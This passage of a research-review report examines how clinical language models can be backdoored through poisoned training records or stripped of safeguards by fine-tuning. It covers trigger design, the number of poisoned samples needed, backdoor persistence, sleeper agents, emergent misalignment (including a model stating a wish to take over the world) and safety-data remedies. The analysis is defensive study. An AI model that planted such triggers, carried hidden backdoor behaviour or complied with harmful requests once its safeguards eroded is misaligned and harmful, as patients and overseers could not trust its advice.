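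General tests of ability can even favour the compromised model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. One version, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of the harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all of those that didn't. It also refused 93% of requests containing a similar phrase, so a tester who guessed almost the right trigger would usually have missed the backdoor. On 100 basic science questions, the original model scored 95%, a version fine-tuned without poison scored 50%, and the poisoned version scored 75%. Part of the loss came from trouble with the multiple-choice format, but anyone choosing between the two fine-tuned versions by exam score would have picked the one with the backdoor.

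### Artificial and natural triggers

An artificial trigger is something that genuine records never contain, such as an invented word or a faint pattern of noise added to an X-ray. Someone has to add it to the patient's record while the model is in use. This lets the attacker choose the victim, but the attacker needs access twice, first to plant the backdoor and later to activate it.

A natural trigger already occurs in ordinary records, so nobody has to insert it deliberately. Examples include a drug name, a sentence from a note template or membership of a patient group. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, a review of healthcare applications, lists demographics, medical codes and symptom phrases as possible triggers. If one of the constructed hospital's clinics used a template that put the same sentence into every note, a backdoor tied to that sentence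 could affect all of the clinic's patients, even after the annotator who planted the backdoor had left.

Many features of an input can act as triggers, not only particular words. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) used triggers that included place names, ranges of network addresses, the language of a request and a formal, bureaucratic style. They paired these with harmful actions such as deleting files or transferring money. The backdoors worked nearly every time the trigger was present and almost never without it. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger was the length of the input. Notes from different hospital departments often differ in length and style, so a trigger based on either could in effect single out a department.

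Other researchers have built backdoors triggered by references to events that happen after the model's release. A hospital can't catch this kind of backdoor by validating the model on past records, because those records don't mention later events.

A common trigger is easier to discover, so an attacker who uses a natural trigger must balance the number of patients it affects against the risk that validation will reveal it. If 20% of the constructed hospital's notes contained the trigger, the combined accuracy would fall from 85% to 68%.

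### Why a few examples can be enough

A very simple model shows why the size of the dataset may hardly matter. Let z be 1 if a note contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, and let q again be the probability of the false answer. Suppose

log(q / (1 − q)) = a + bz

where a sets the model's general tendency to give the false answer and b is the extra effect of the trigger. Training adjusts both numbers a little after each example. If the step size is η, an example with the false answer changes b by +η(1 − q)z, and an example with the correct answer changes it by −ηqz.

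An honest note without the trigger has z = 0, so it doesn't change b, however many such notes there are. These notes keep the value of a low, which is why the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent. If the trigger is artificial, every note with z = 1 is poisoned, so every change to b is upward. The earlier formula, k/(k + m), leads to the same conclusion when k and m count only the notes that contain the trigger, because m is zero and q approaches 1.

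In a real language model, the weights that respond to the trigger also process other text, so training on clean examples can disturb what the model has learned about the trigger. One poisoned example is rarely enough, because each training step changes the weights only slightly. The researchers who reported the near-constant result suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data to learn the backdoor.

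Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, studied attention heads in compromised text models. These components determine how much weight each word gets when the model processes the others. In an ordinary sentence, a head might focus on a word that matters to the meaning. When the trigger was present, some heads shifted their focus to it.

### About 250 documents at every model size

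*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports the largest test of this idea. In 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. In the main comparison, each model was trained on about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers spread 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data.

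The backdoor was designed to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents it worked at every model size tested, and with 100 it did not. For the largest model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data. Success was measured by how improbable the text became after the trigger. An increase of 50 on this scale meant noticeable damage, and the successful attacks produced increases above 200.

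The team's fine-tuning experiments are closer to what a hospital does. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared, and repeated the test on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. A separate backdoor made GPT-3.5 answer in German rather than English. At all three dataset sizes, the number of poisoned examples needed for it to work more than 80% of the time was between 50 and 90. In the constructed hospital, that would be less than 1% of the 10,000 notes.

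The researchers also fitted a curve to the Llama results, which implies that a dataset 100 times larger would need only three or four more poisoned examples for the same success rate. They warn that other formulas could fit the data about as well, so the curve is better evidence that the number needed depends only weakly on dataset size than it is of an exact rule.

These behaviours are much simpler than clinical advice. Each requires the same kind of response to every input, such as gibberish, German or compliance, and the models could already produce all of them. Gibberish would also alert a clinician at once, whereas a harmful recommendation has to fit the patient well enough that a doctor might accept it. The researchers say it is still unknown whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data, so a hospital shouldn't assume that 250 poisoned samples, or 50 to 90, is the number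 needed to produce a false prescription.

### When the count matters and when the share matters

The attack by Yang and colleagues needed a large share of poisoned examples. It had no trigger, so each clean answer in the training data directly opposed the poisoned ones. The fine-tuning experiments that needed only dozens of poisoned examples used a trigger that never appeared in the clean data. The results are compatible because they concern different values of m.

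With a natural trigger, m depends on how common the trigger is. Suppose the attacker of the constructed hospital wants a false recommendation for a group of patients who account for 50 of the honest notes on the question. The attacker needs about 50 false examples to match those notes. If the hospital collects ten times as much data with the same mix of patients, it has 500 honest notes from the group, and the attacker needs about 500 false examples. More data therefore protects these patients, but it would not protect them if the trigger were an invented word that appears in no honest note. A combination of ordinary features can also be so rare that few honest notes contain it.

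This distinction weakens one of the warnings in Abtahi's analysis. In its opening scenario, an insider adds about 250 poisoned images to a dataset of a million, and a radiology model then misses early lung cancers more often in certain demographic groups. Abtahi argues that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough regardless of dataset size. That may be true when the trigger is an unusual mark on the image. But a dataset of a million images would probably contain many correctly labelled images from the same demographic groups, which would counteract the poisoned ones. The experiments that found a near-constant number of poisoned samples to be enough don't show that 250 images would work when the trigger is a demographic group.

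### From mortality prediction to counselling

Research on backdoors in clinical language models began with much simpler systems. In *BadCLM*, Lyu, Bi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned and attacked four small BERT-type models, which sort text into categories and don't write recommendations. The models read notes from the first 48 hours of an intensive-care stay and predicted whether the patient would die in hospital. The team used 14,068 hospital stays from MIMIC-III for training and 3,107 for testing. To plant the backdoor, they inserted meaningless strings of letters into some notes and reversed the recorded outcome. They also changed the training procedure so that some attention heads would focus on the trigger, which an attacker with access only to the records could not do.

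The table gives ordinary performance as AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Model | AUC, clean model | AUC, backdoored model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (general text) | 0.77 | 0.76 | 88% |
| BioRoberta (scientific papers) | 0.83 | 0.86 | 91% |
| BioBERT (biomedical papers) | 0.76 | 0.75 | 90% |
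| ClinicalBERT (hospital notes) | 0.79 | 0.79 | 91% |

The AUC figures would not have exposed the backdoor, but some of the attack's success may have had other causes. About 88% of the test patients survived, so a model that always predicted survival would have been right that often. The backdoored ClinicalBERT was right 89.5% of the time when the attack made deaths look like survivals. An untampered model may also have missed many of those deaths, but the study doesn't report how many. The reverse attack, which made survivors look like deaths, is stronger evidence. It also had a success rate of 90%, and an untampered model would rarely make that mistake in a group where most patients live.

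Medical-imaging research has since tested both natural and artificial triggers. *BadToken* (2025) used a natural one, the mark on an X-ray that shows the patient's left side. A model trained on 2,000 chest images to write diagnoses added harmful suggestions in 98% of tests with the trigger, and for one of the 50 clean test images. Because real X-rays often carry such a mark, a hospital's own test images might well set off the backdoor and reveal it.

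In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) attacked four models that match medical images with written labels. A hospital can adapt such a model by training a learned prompt, a small set of numbers that accompany the labels, while leaving the model itself unchanged. In one scenario, the hospital sends clean images to a service provider and gets back a compromised prompt. The artificial trigger combined a nearly invisible noise pattern with a small patch.

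Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the models assigned the attacker's chosen label to 82% to 100% of the images with the trigger. For COVID-19 X-rays, one model's ordinary accuracy was 81.3% with the compromised prompt and 82.2% with a clean one. On another set of X-rays, the same model's accuracy fell from 58.5% with a clean prompt to 47.2% with the compromised one, so someone with a clean prompt for comparison could sometimes detect the damage.

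A compromised prompt can also work on a model other than the one it was made for. Khan and colleagues found that backdoors from MedCLIP, a chest X-ray model, remained almost fully effective on BioMedCLIP, which other developers had trained on a broader collection of medical images. Backdoors from BioMedCLIP were much weaker on MedCLIP. The healthcare review also describes research in which one backdoored LoRA file can affect many applications.

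The experiment closest to clinical advice concerns psychological counselling. In *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*, Xia, Shang and Zhang (2026) imagined two people who join a data-collection project together, one as the client and one as the counsellor, so that they control both sides of the conversations they contribute. The trigger was an ordinary expression of despair, and the planted behaviour was to recommend a named antidepressant in the next reply. The team fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, on two sets of Chinese counselling dialogues.

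One hundred poisoned dialogues were far too few to plant the backdoor reliably. The attack succeeded in 8% to 19% of tests, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 82% to 92% when 500 dialogues were poisoned. The clean models never recommended a named antidepressant in these tests. The poisoned models did so less than 0.5% of the time in ordinary conversations, and their scores for empathy and counselling skill, which other AI models assigned, hardly changed. Naming an antidepressant is closer to a clinical recommendation than producing gibberish is.

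Xia and colleagues describe the 500 poisoned replies as less than 0.6% of the turns in the training data. The poisoned share of dialogues is much larger. One dataset has roughly one poisoned dialogue for every ten clean ones, and the other has roughly one for every five.

An English version of the test also suggests that the share of poisoned dialogues may matter. With the same ratio of poisoned to clean dialogues as in the larger Chinese dataset, 137 poisoned dialogues gave a success rate of 96% on the Llama model. In the larger Chinese dataset, 200 had given 44%. If only the count mattered, the English attack should have done worse. The language and source material also differed, so the comparison is not conclusive. The share could still matter because clients in clean dialogues also express despair, and a larger dataset would contain more of these dialogues to counteract the attack.

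The team also tested whether a backdoor could steer a longer conversation. Over fifteen replies, models trained with 500 poisoned dialogues guided the user towards professional assessment, therapy or medication in 75% to 93% of replies. Clean models given the same conversations did so in 43% to 67% of replies, and such guidance may be good advice for a desperate person. The attack added between 8 and 50 percentage points, mostly early in the conversation.

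### Does later training remove a backdoor?

A hospital can inherit a backdoor from its supplier's base model or acquire one through its own data. Someone attacking the base model probably doesn't know the hospital's templates and would need a trigger that many hospitals use, such as a drug name or diagnosis code. An insider can choose a trigger specific to the hospital. With LoRA, an inherited backdoor remains in the base model's weights, W₀, and the added matrices BA can at most counteract it. A backdoor from the hospital's own data is in BA, so deleting the file that stores those matrices removes it.

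Restarting each quarter's training from the same base model helps once someone has deleted the poisoned records, but if the base model itself contains a backdoor, each restart brings it back.

In the simple formula, training on clean data can't remove a backdoor, because examples with z = 0 never change b. Real models do forget a backdoor to some extent. In *MetaBackdoor*, researchers took a model with a backdoor that made it reveal its hidden instructions and fine-tuned it to sort news articles. The attack success rate fell to about 40%. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base, so its accuracy didn't show that the backdoor was still there.

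Much longer training can weaken a backdoor further. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fine-tuning Llama on clean data reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero within 100,000 examples, ten times the size of the constructed hospital's dataset. Examples that directly oppose the planted behaviour work faster. For the GPT-3.5 model that switched to German, 100 examples of German questions with English answers brought the success rate below 30%. The researchers didn't need the trigger for this, but they did need to know what the backdoor did, and a hospital that suspects a backdoor usually knows neither.

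The fine-tuning method may also matter, though the sources disagree about how. Abtahi states that backdoors planted through LoRA resist overwriting. The GPT-3.5 researchers suggest nearly the opposite, that their backdoor may have been easier to remove because OpenAI's service probably changes only a small number of weights. Neither explanation has been tested directly, because Abtahi ran no experiments and the GPT-3.5 researchers could not see how OpenAI's service works.

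Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and prefer safer answers, has had mixed results against backdoors. Xia and colleagues tried two methods on a counselling model that recommended an antidepressant in 84% of triggered tests. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, the rate was 85%. Reinforcement learning, in which a separate model scored answers for safety, reduced it to 51%. The training examples came from a general safety dataset, which may contain little that discourages a counsellor from naming an ordinary drug.

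In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model write insecure computer code. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that the backdoor remained active after reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. It persisted more in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden text before answering. Huang and colleagues note that *Sleeper Agents* also found that training against attacks may teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely instead of removing the behaviour. But a backdoor planted in pretraining may not last as well. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, the attack that made models comply with harmful requests was the one that mostly failed to survive later training.

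An attacker who expects the hospital to fine-tune the model can also design a backdoor to survive it. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) introduced one such backdoor, in which the attacker chooses a trigger so that learning the backdoor changes the model in similar ways to learning ordinary tasks. The researchers tested it by training the model on clean data for the original task, then on programming and mathematics. Tests of backdoors that weren't designed to survive fine-tuning may therefore overstate how much protection ordinary fine-tuning provides.

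Some researchers try to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger. Huang and colleagues planted a second backdoor, with a known trigger, in a model that already had one. They then trained the model to ignore the known trigger, hoping this would also remove the original backdoor. A test of such a method has to separate its effect from ordinary forgetting, so *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) also trained its compromised models on text without any triggers for comparison.

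Planting the second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of experiments. In others, the original survived fully or partly, or its trigger now set off the new behaviour. After the team trained away the known backdoor, the original worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 tests. The harmful action had stopped, but the model's internal activity still showed traces of the original trigger. When the researchers planted two to four backdoors together, adding another erased only about 36% of them. All the experiments used one model, Qwen3-8B, and backdoors the researchers planted themselves.

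Repairing a medical model has proved less reliable. Khan and colleagues trained a new prompt on a small set of clean images and made it differ from the compromised prompt. On COVID-19 X-rays, this reduced one model's attack success rate from 99.6% to 5.1%. On images of bowel-cancer tissue, another model's rate fell only from 95.5% to 66.6%. That model's ordinary accuracy rose from 89.3% to 96.2%, so a hospital that judged the repair by ordinary accuracy would have thought it had worked.

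## How does fine-tuning weaken the model's safeguards?

A fine-tuned model may lose some of its safeguards even if it keeps its medical knowledge. An attacker can cause this loss deliberately, but a hospital can also cause it unintentionally by training on ordinary data. Safeguards can remain intact even when a model's recommendations have been falsified.

### What safeguards do in a clinic

A clinical model that refuses harmful requests protects patients from users who might harm them. *Towards Safe Large Language Models for Medicine* (Han, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) calls a model medically safe if its output is consistent with the American Medical Association's nine principles of ethics, which include honesty, confidentiality and responsibility to the patient. When the researchers asked how a physician could manipulate laboratory results to cover up an error, a medical model offered suggestions,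 while a version with safety training declined and advised reporting the error.

Most safeguards in a clinic are routine. A recommendation model should point out a contraindication (a condition or another drug that makes a treatment dangerous), urge emergency care when the symptoms call for it, and admit when the record doesn't support a firm conclusion. PatientSafetyBench, a set of 466 patient questions, tests for dangerous advice, overconfident diagnosis, prescribing for an individual without a proper examination, misinformation and discrimination. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) scored answers to these questions from 1 (a refusal that directs the patient to safe help) through 2 (a cautious answer with suitable warnings) to 5 (severely harmful). They counted 1 and 2 as safe.

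Real medical advice often fails this standard. In one exchange from an online consultation service, a patient with pain and a swollen, tender neck 36 hours after a partial root canal asked whether to fly and go diving the next day. The reply said there was no need to postpone the trip and prescribed specific doses of an antibiotic and painkillers without asking about allergies or other drugs. It received a 5 in Shi and colleagues' review.

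### Why unrelated training can erode them

The supplier of a base model usually trains safeguards into it before release, and these depend on the same weights as the model's other answers. During fine-tuning, the training loss covers only the hospital's examples. If none of them calls for a refusal or a warning, the loss doesn't rise when the model becomes less likely to give one.

A short calculation shows when they weaken. Let s be the logarithm of the probability that the model refuses a certain harmful request. Its gradient, gₛ, is a list that gives, for each weight, how fast s rises as that weight increases. Let gₜ be the same kind of list for the answer in a training example. A training step of size η changes the weights by ηgₜ, which changes s by approximately

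Δs ≈ η gₛ · gₜ

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the training answer and the refusal depend on different weights, the sum is close to zero and training on that answer barely changes how likely the refusal is. If the weight changes that make the answer more likely also make the refusal less likely, the sum is negative, and each such example weakens the safeguard even though it mentions nothing harmful.

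Small reductions in s can add up over training. If the example hospital trains on its 10,000 notes in batches of ten, one pass takes 1,000 steps. If each step lowers s by 0.001, s falls by 1 in total, and the refusal probability drops from 98% to about 36%. Real changes wouldn't be this uniform, but nothing in the hospital's training loss would prevent s from falling.

### Deliberate training on harmful compliance

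An attacker who controls the training can make the sum strongly negative by using examples in which the model complies with harmful requests. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that a few harmful examples could undo a model's safety training, and that harmless data could too (recounted in *Lost in Refusal*, 2026). A customer's fine-tuning may therefore remove safeguards that a model had when its supplier released it.

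Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, call tampering accidental when developers weaken a model's safeguards as a side effect of adapting it for a harmless use, and malicious when someone changes the model to make it behave harmfully. They count tampering as successful only if the model complies with more unsafe requests while largely keeping its general abilities. The second condition matters because a badly damaged model may stop refusing but give little useful help. When the team dropped this condition, Qwen3-8B's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 59% to 18%.

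The team tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights against nine kinds of tampering. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. For each model and attack, they tried 40 training configurations and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's general-knowledge score by no more than a tenth. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. In smaller tests with a 32-billion-weight and a 70-billion-weight model, harmful fine-tuning raised the scores to 0.86 and 0.93, so these larger models were no safer.

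Harmless fine-tuning also raised harmfulness, though less than malicious attacks did. For Llama 3 8B, the average harmfulness score was 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious attacks. Even the 0.35 figure comes from a search for the worst configuration, which a hospital would have no reason to run, so it is a better estimate of what could go wrong than of what usually does. The starting point also matters, since one Mistral model scored 0.64 before any tampering.

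Hossain and colleagues tested several methods for building safeguards that resist later training, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. One released model with such safeguards lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it scored only about 0.18 on general knowledge, compared with 0.45 for the unprotected model. Some methods helped against a deliberately weakened attack, so they may offer more protection against limited contamination than against someone who controls the whole training run. A hospital therefore can't rely on the supplier's safety training if an intruder or a dishonest employee can fine-tune the model or replace the LoRA file.

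### Ordinary training on harmless data

The kind of harmless data used for fine-tuning can make a large difference to how much the safeguards weaken. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They used three collections of general or programming instructions with answers, a set of school mathematics problems, and MedQA, the medical exam questions mentioned earlier. They trained each LoRA version on 1,600 examples, then tested the models on 288 harmful requests that were general rather than clinical.

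In 84 of the 138 versions, the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Nearly all of these versions were trained on the general or programming instructions. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.7% of the requests before fine-tuning, 34% to 59% after LoRA training on those collections, and 54% to 84% after full fine-tuning on them. Repeating a run with a different random order could change the result by as much as 26 percentage points, so a good test result for one model doesn't guarantee that next quarter's model will behave the same way.

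None of the 24 versions trained on MedQA crossed the 10-point threshold. The largest increase was about four points, and Gemma 3 12B complied with fewer harmful requests after training. Training on medical material therefore doesn't necessarily weaken safeguards. A plausible explanation is that exam questions teach a narrow task, whereas varied instructions with direct answers teach a general habit of doing what the user asks. The constructed hospital's data shares a feature with each, since its notes all call for one kind of task but its recommendations are free text. The experiment doesn't show which feature would matter more.

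Cao and colleagues also found that models with weakened refusals still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but this distinction had less effect on how they began their answers. They trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal activity and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the classifier separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before in every version, including one that complied with 92% of the harmful requests. At the last position before the answer, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in models with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others.

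*What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in Gemma 3 27B without fine-tuning it for the test. The model refused fourteen of twenty unsafe clinical requests and complied with six. For all six, a tool that translates the model's internal activity into text produced signs of safety concern. The sample is small, and the translations may partly reflect the tool's own knowledge, but the results are consistent with Cao and colleagues' finding that a model can recognize harm without refusing it.

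Safeguards can start to weaken early in fine-tuning. In Cao and colleagues' LoRA runs that ended with weakened refusals, harmful compliance had risen by a median of 9 points after 200 examples, out of a final rise of 22. A hospital with a small dataset therefore can't assume that its training was too short to weaken the model's safeguards.

The data in these experiments is called harmless because it contains no harmful requests, but records of real medical conversations also contain careless answers, which can teach unsafe conduct directly. Shi and colleagues had a recent OpenAI model score about 100,000 conversations between patients and doctors from the consultation service, and it rated fewer than 28% of the replies as relatively safe. Some of the low scores may be due more to the scoring standard than to the doctors' conduct. PatientSafetyBench treats a personalized dose as unsafe, but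 a doctor may properly prescribe one, and a hospital may want its model to suggest one to a clinician. The failure to recognize a possible emergency in the root canal case is harder to defend, whoever the user is.

### Bad medical advice that changes general conduct

Training on bad advice can also make a model misbehave on subjects unrelated to medicine, which researchers call emergent misalignment. It differs from a weakened refusal because the model may give a harmful answer to an innocent question. *Activation Oracles* (2025) gives examples from models trained on narrow sets of bad advice, including recommendations of self-harm and a stated desire to take over the world.

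In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the wrong answers in any of these fields made it broadly misaligned. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones, and a hospital's reviewers are less likely to notice them.

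The content of the answers caused the misalignment. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that harmless versions of the same datasets don't produce comparable misalignment. One explanation is that the model learns a general character from the examples. Training on bad advice can make such answers more probable by strengthening the character of a careless or malicious adviser, instead of changing the model's medical facts one by one. That character then also affects the model's answers on other subjects.

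LoRA doesn't prevent this. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* reports that other researchers reproduced the effect in several model families, with methods ranging from full fine-tuning to rank-1 LoRA. Rank-1 LoRA trains only 8,192 numbers for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix.

The share of bad advice in the training data matters a great deal, but the threshold varies between experiments. In Kaplan's experiment with harmful medical advice, the share needed to cause misalignment depended on whether the model reasoned before answering. In *Activation Oracles*, half of each training set was bad advice and half was ordinary conversation. Bad medical advice caused negligible misalignment in both models tested, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B. Of the six combinations of model and dataset, only Qwen3-8B trained on risky financial advice was clearly affected, with a misalignment rate of 18% (±8 points). The researchers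 concluded that the ordinary conversations had suppressed the effect.

These results suggest that 100 falsified answers among the hypothetical hospital's 10,000 notes would probably not change its model's general behavior, even if they made half the recommendations about the painkiller wrong, so a test of general behavior could miss the attack. The risk of broad misalignment is greater when most of the training data is bad, which could happen if a contractor supplied all the answers or if a fault in another AI model affected nearly all of the answers it generated.

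Stopping the training early helps in many cases but may not help here. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that early stopping usually avoided emergent misalignment while retaining more than 90% of task performance. Training on reckless medical advice was an exception, because the misalignment appeared early and the researchers could not separate it from learning the task itself. They suggest this happened because reckless advice to patients is close in meaning to the questions they used to test for misalignment, whereas insecure code, another common source of the problem, is not.

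Changing the base model's pretraining didn't help either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose pretraining had given them different general tendencies, including one that had seen extra text about well-behaved AI. After further training on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, all four became misaligned and gave comparably extreme answers, even the models that had behaved better beforehand.

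### Medical models and their general counterparts

If medical fine-tuning usually weakened safeguards, medical models would comply with more harmful requests than the general models they were built from. In an early study in 2024, Han, Kumar and colleagues tested six medical models on 900 harmful medical requests from their own benchmark, later known as MedSafetyBench, and on 330 general ones from earlier research. The medical models readily complied with both kinds, but as far as the researchers knew, neither these models nor the general models they were built from had received safety training. The medical models lacked safeguards from the start, so the study doesn't show that medical fine-tuning removed them.

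Newer comparisons start with better-protected models. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, wrote 1,100 medically realistic queries about subjects such as overdose, covert poisoning and dangerous drug interactions. Another AI model judged whether each answer was unsafe and whether it contained practical guidance for causing harm. The table shows two general models, each followed by medical models from the same family.

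| Model | Unsafe answers | Practical harmful guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (general) | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct Medical-Finetuned | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 Aloe Beta 8B | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B UltraMedical | 61.2% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct (general) | 20.7% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5 Aloe Beta 7B | 22.6% | 19.1% |

The medical models based on Llama range from slightly to far less safe than the general Llama model. For Qwen, the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Knowing that a model is medical is therefore little help in judging its safeguards. The choice of base model can matter as much as the medical training, since the general Qwen model gave more unsafe answers than one of the medical Llama models.

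*The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues, 2025) describes models whose developers made safety a separate stage of training. They first trained the models on about two million examples, some 80% of them medical, and merged the resulting weights with those of the general Instruct model. They then trained the merged model on pairs of better and worse answers, including a set designed to help it resist attempts to trick it into dangerous output. They report significantly improved safety on bias and toxicity, and resistance to kinds of trickery not included in the training.

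The two teams measured different things, so the results of Li, Sun and colleagues don't necessarily contradict this. A model that resists toxic language and trickery may still give an unsafe answer to a dangerous question that sounds like ordinary medicine. The comparison with Llama Instruct also doesn't cleanly measure how far safeguards eroded, because Aloe's medical training began with the pretrained Llama model, before its developer Meta had trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Aloe received some of Meta's safeguards only through the merger, so it may never have acquired the rest, rather than having lost them.

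*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test that uses multi-turn conversations, gives a more direct comparison. II-Medical, a medical model fine-tuned from Qwen3, scored 4.50 for safety at 8 billion weights, compared with 5.60 for Qwen3. At 32 billion weights, Qwen3 scored higher, at 6.40, but II-Medical scored only 4.85, so the loss was larger.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts in a simulated patient room, where a model gives commands to a robot. The 270 harmful instructions included ignoring an emergency alarm and giving a patient someone else's medication. Medical fine-tuning did not significantly improve overall safety. Across all 72 models in the study, the average rate of ethical violations was 54.4%, so many general models were already unsafe in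 this setting.

A model's general safeguards may not cover some clinical dangers even before fine-tuning. *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment* (2025) found that, before any further training, four models tended to answer ethically inappropriate health requests with caution but accepted requests that were dangerous to society or the healthcare system. A hospital that finds an unsafe answer after fine-tuning therefore needs to check how the base model answers the same request before attributing the problem to the training.

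### Adding safety examples, and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to include examples of the conduct the hospital wants to keep. If a share ρ of the training examples show the model refusing the request in the earlier calculation, the average change per step becomes

Δs ≈ η[(1 − ρ) gₛ · gₜ + ρ|gₛ|²]

where |gₛ|² is the sum of the squares of the entries in gₛ. The new term is never negative. If the ordinary examples push against refusal with a tenth of the strength of a safety example, a share of one in eleven is enough to balance them. The constructed hospital would need to add 1,000 safety examples to its 10,000 notes. In practice, it can't include every dangerous request in its training, and an example about one request may do less to protect the response to another.

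Han, Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning medical models on harmful requests paired with safe responses significantly reduced the models' compliance with harmful requests. Shi and colleagues tested how much safety data to mix with real doctors' answers. They used an AI model to rewrite unsafe replies, and five clinicians checked 25,000 of the rewrites in three rounds. They added 20,000 examples chosen by software to complete the safety set. They then varied how often training drew from this set instead of from 50,000 unscreened conversations, while keeping the total amount of training the same.

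The table shows the share of safe answers on PatientSafetyBench and a score for general medical usefulness on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with marking criteria written by doctors.

| Share drawn from safety data | Llama 3.1 8B: safe answers | Llama 3.1 8B: usefulness | Qwen3 8B: safe answers | Qwen3 8B: usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 19.9 | 69.7% | 33.5 |
| 25% | 42.7% | 20.5 | 71.9% | 33.9 |
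| 50% | 55.6% | 21.3 | 78.5% | 34.2 |
| 75% | 64.2% | 20.1 | 82.6% | 33.2 |
| 100% | 74.7% | 19.8 | 86.3% | 33.0 |

Safety rose with every increase in the share of safety examples, while usefulness hardly changed. Usefulness peaked slightly at 50% in both models, but a difference of about one point could easily come from the randomness of training. Even when Llama was trained only on safety data, a quarter of its answers were unsafe. The table compares the mixtures only with one another, so it shows the benefit of the safety examples but not how much training changed either model from its original state.

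Five clinicians can't check every example in a large collection, so Shi and colleagues also tested software that selects suitable ones. It gives each candidate example a weight and trains the model on the candidates and the clinician-checked answers together. If the model still gives a candidate a low probability, the software lowers its weight, because the candidate fits poorly with the checked answers. An added term keeps the weights from concentrating on a few examples. The software then keeps the 80% of candidates with the highest weights.

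Llama gave safe answers to 69.3% of the questions after training on the selected candidates, compared with 57.3% after training on all of them. Part of this gain may not come from the selection, because training on a random 80% of the candidates gave 62.9%, even though a random subset should contain about the same proportion of unsafe answers as the full set. The software's 4.6-point lead over the best competing method, which reached 64.7%, is smaller than the unexplained 5.6-point gain from random selection, so the evidence that it outperforms other methods is weaker than the evidence that safety examples help.

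More safety training can make a model refuse requests it should answer, and neither score in the table directly counts these refusals. Shi and colleagues found that most answers received a 2 and few received a 1, which suggests that the models usually gave cautious information instead of refusing. But PatientSafetyBench consists of risky questions, so it doesn't measure how often the models would refuse routine ones. A standard written for patients could also make a model less likely to suggest doses to the clinicians it is supposed to help.

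Measuring how often a model wrongly refuses requires harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Nakao and Takemoto rewrote each of their 270 harmful instructions as a harmless one of similar length and structure, and counted explicit refusals of the harmless version as errors. A hospital could do the same with its own cases, for example by pairing a request for a lethal dose with a question about the maximum safe dose.

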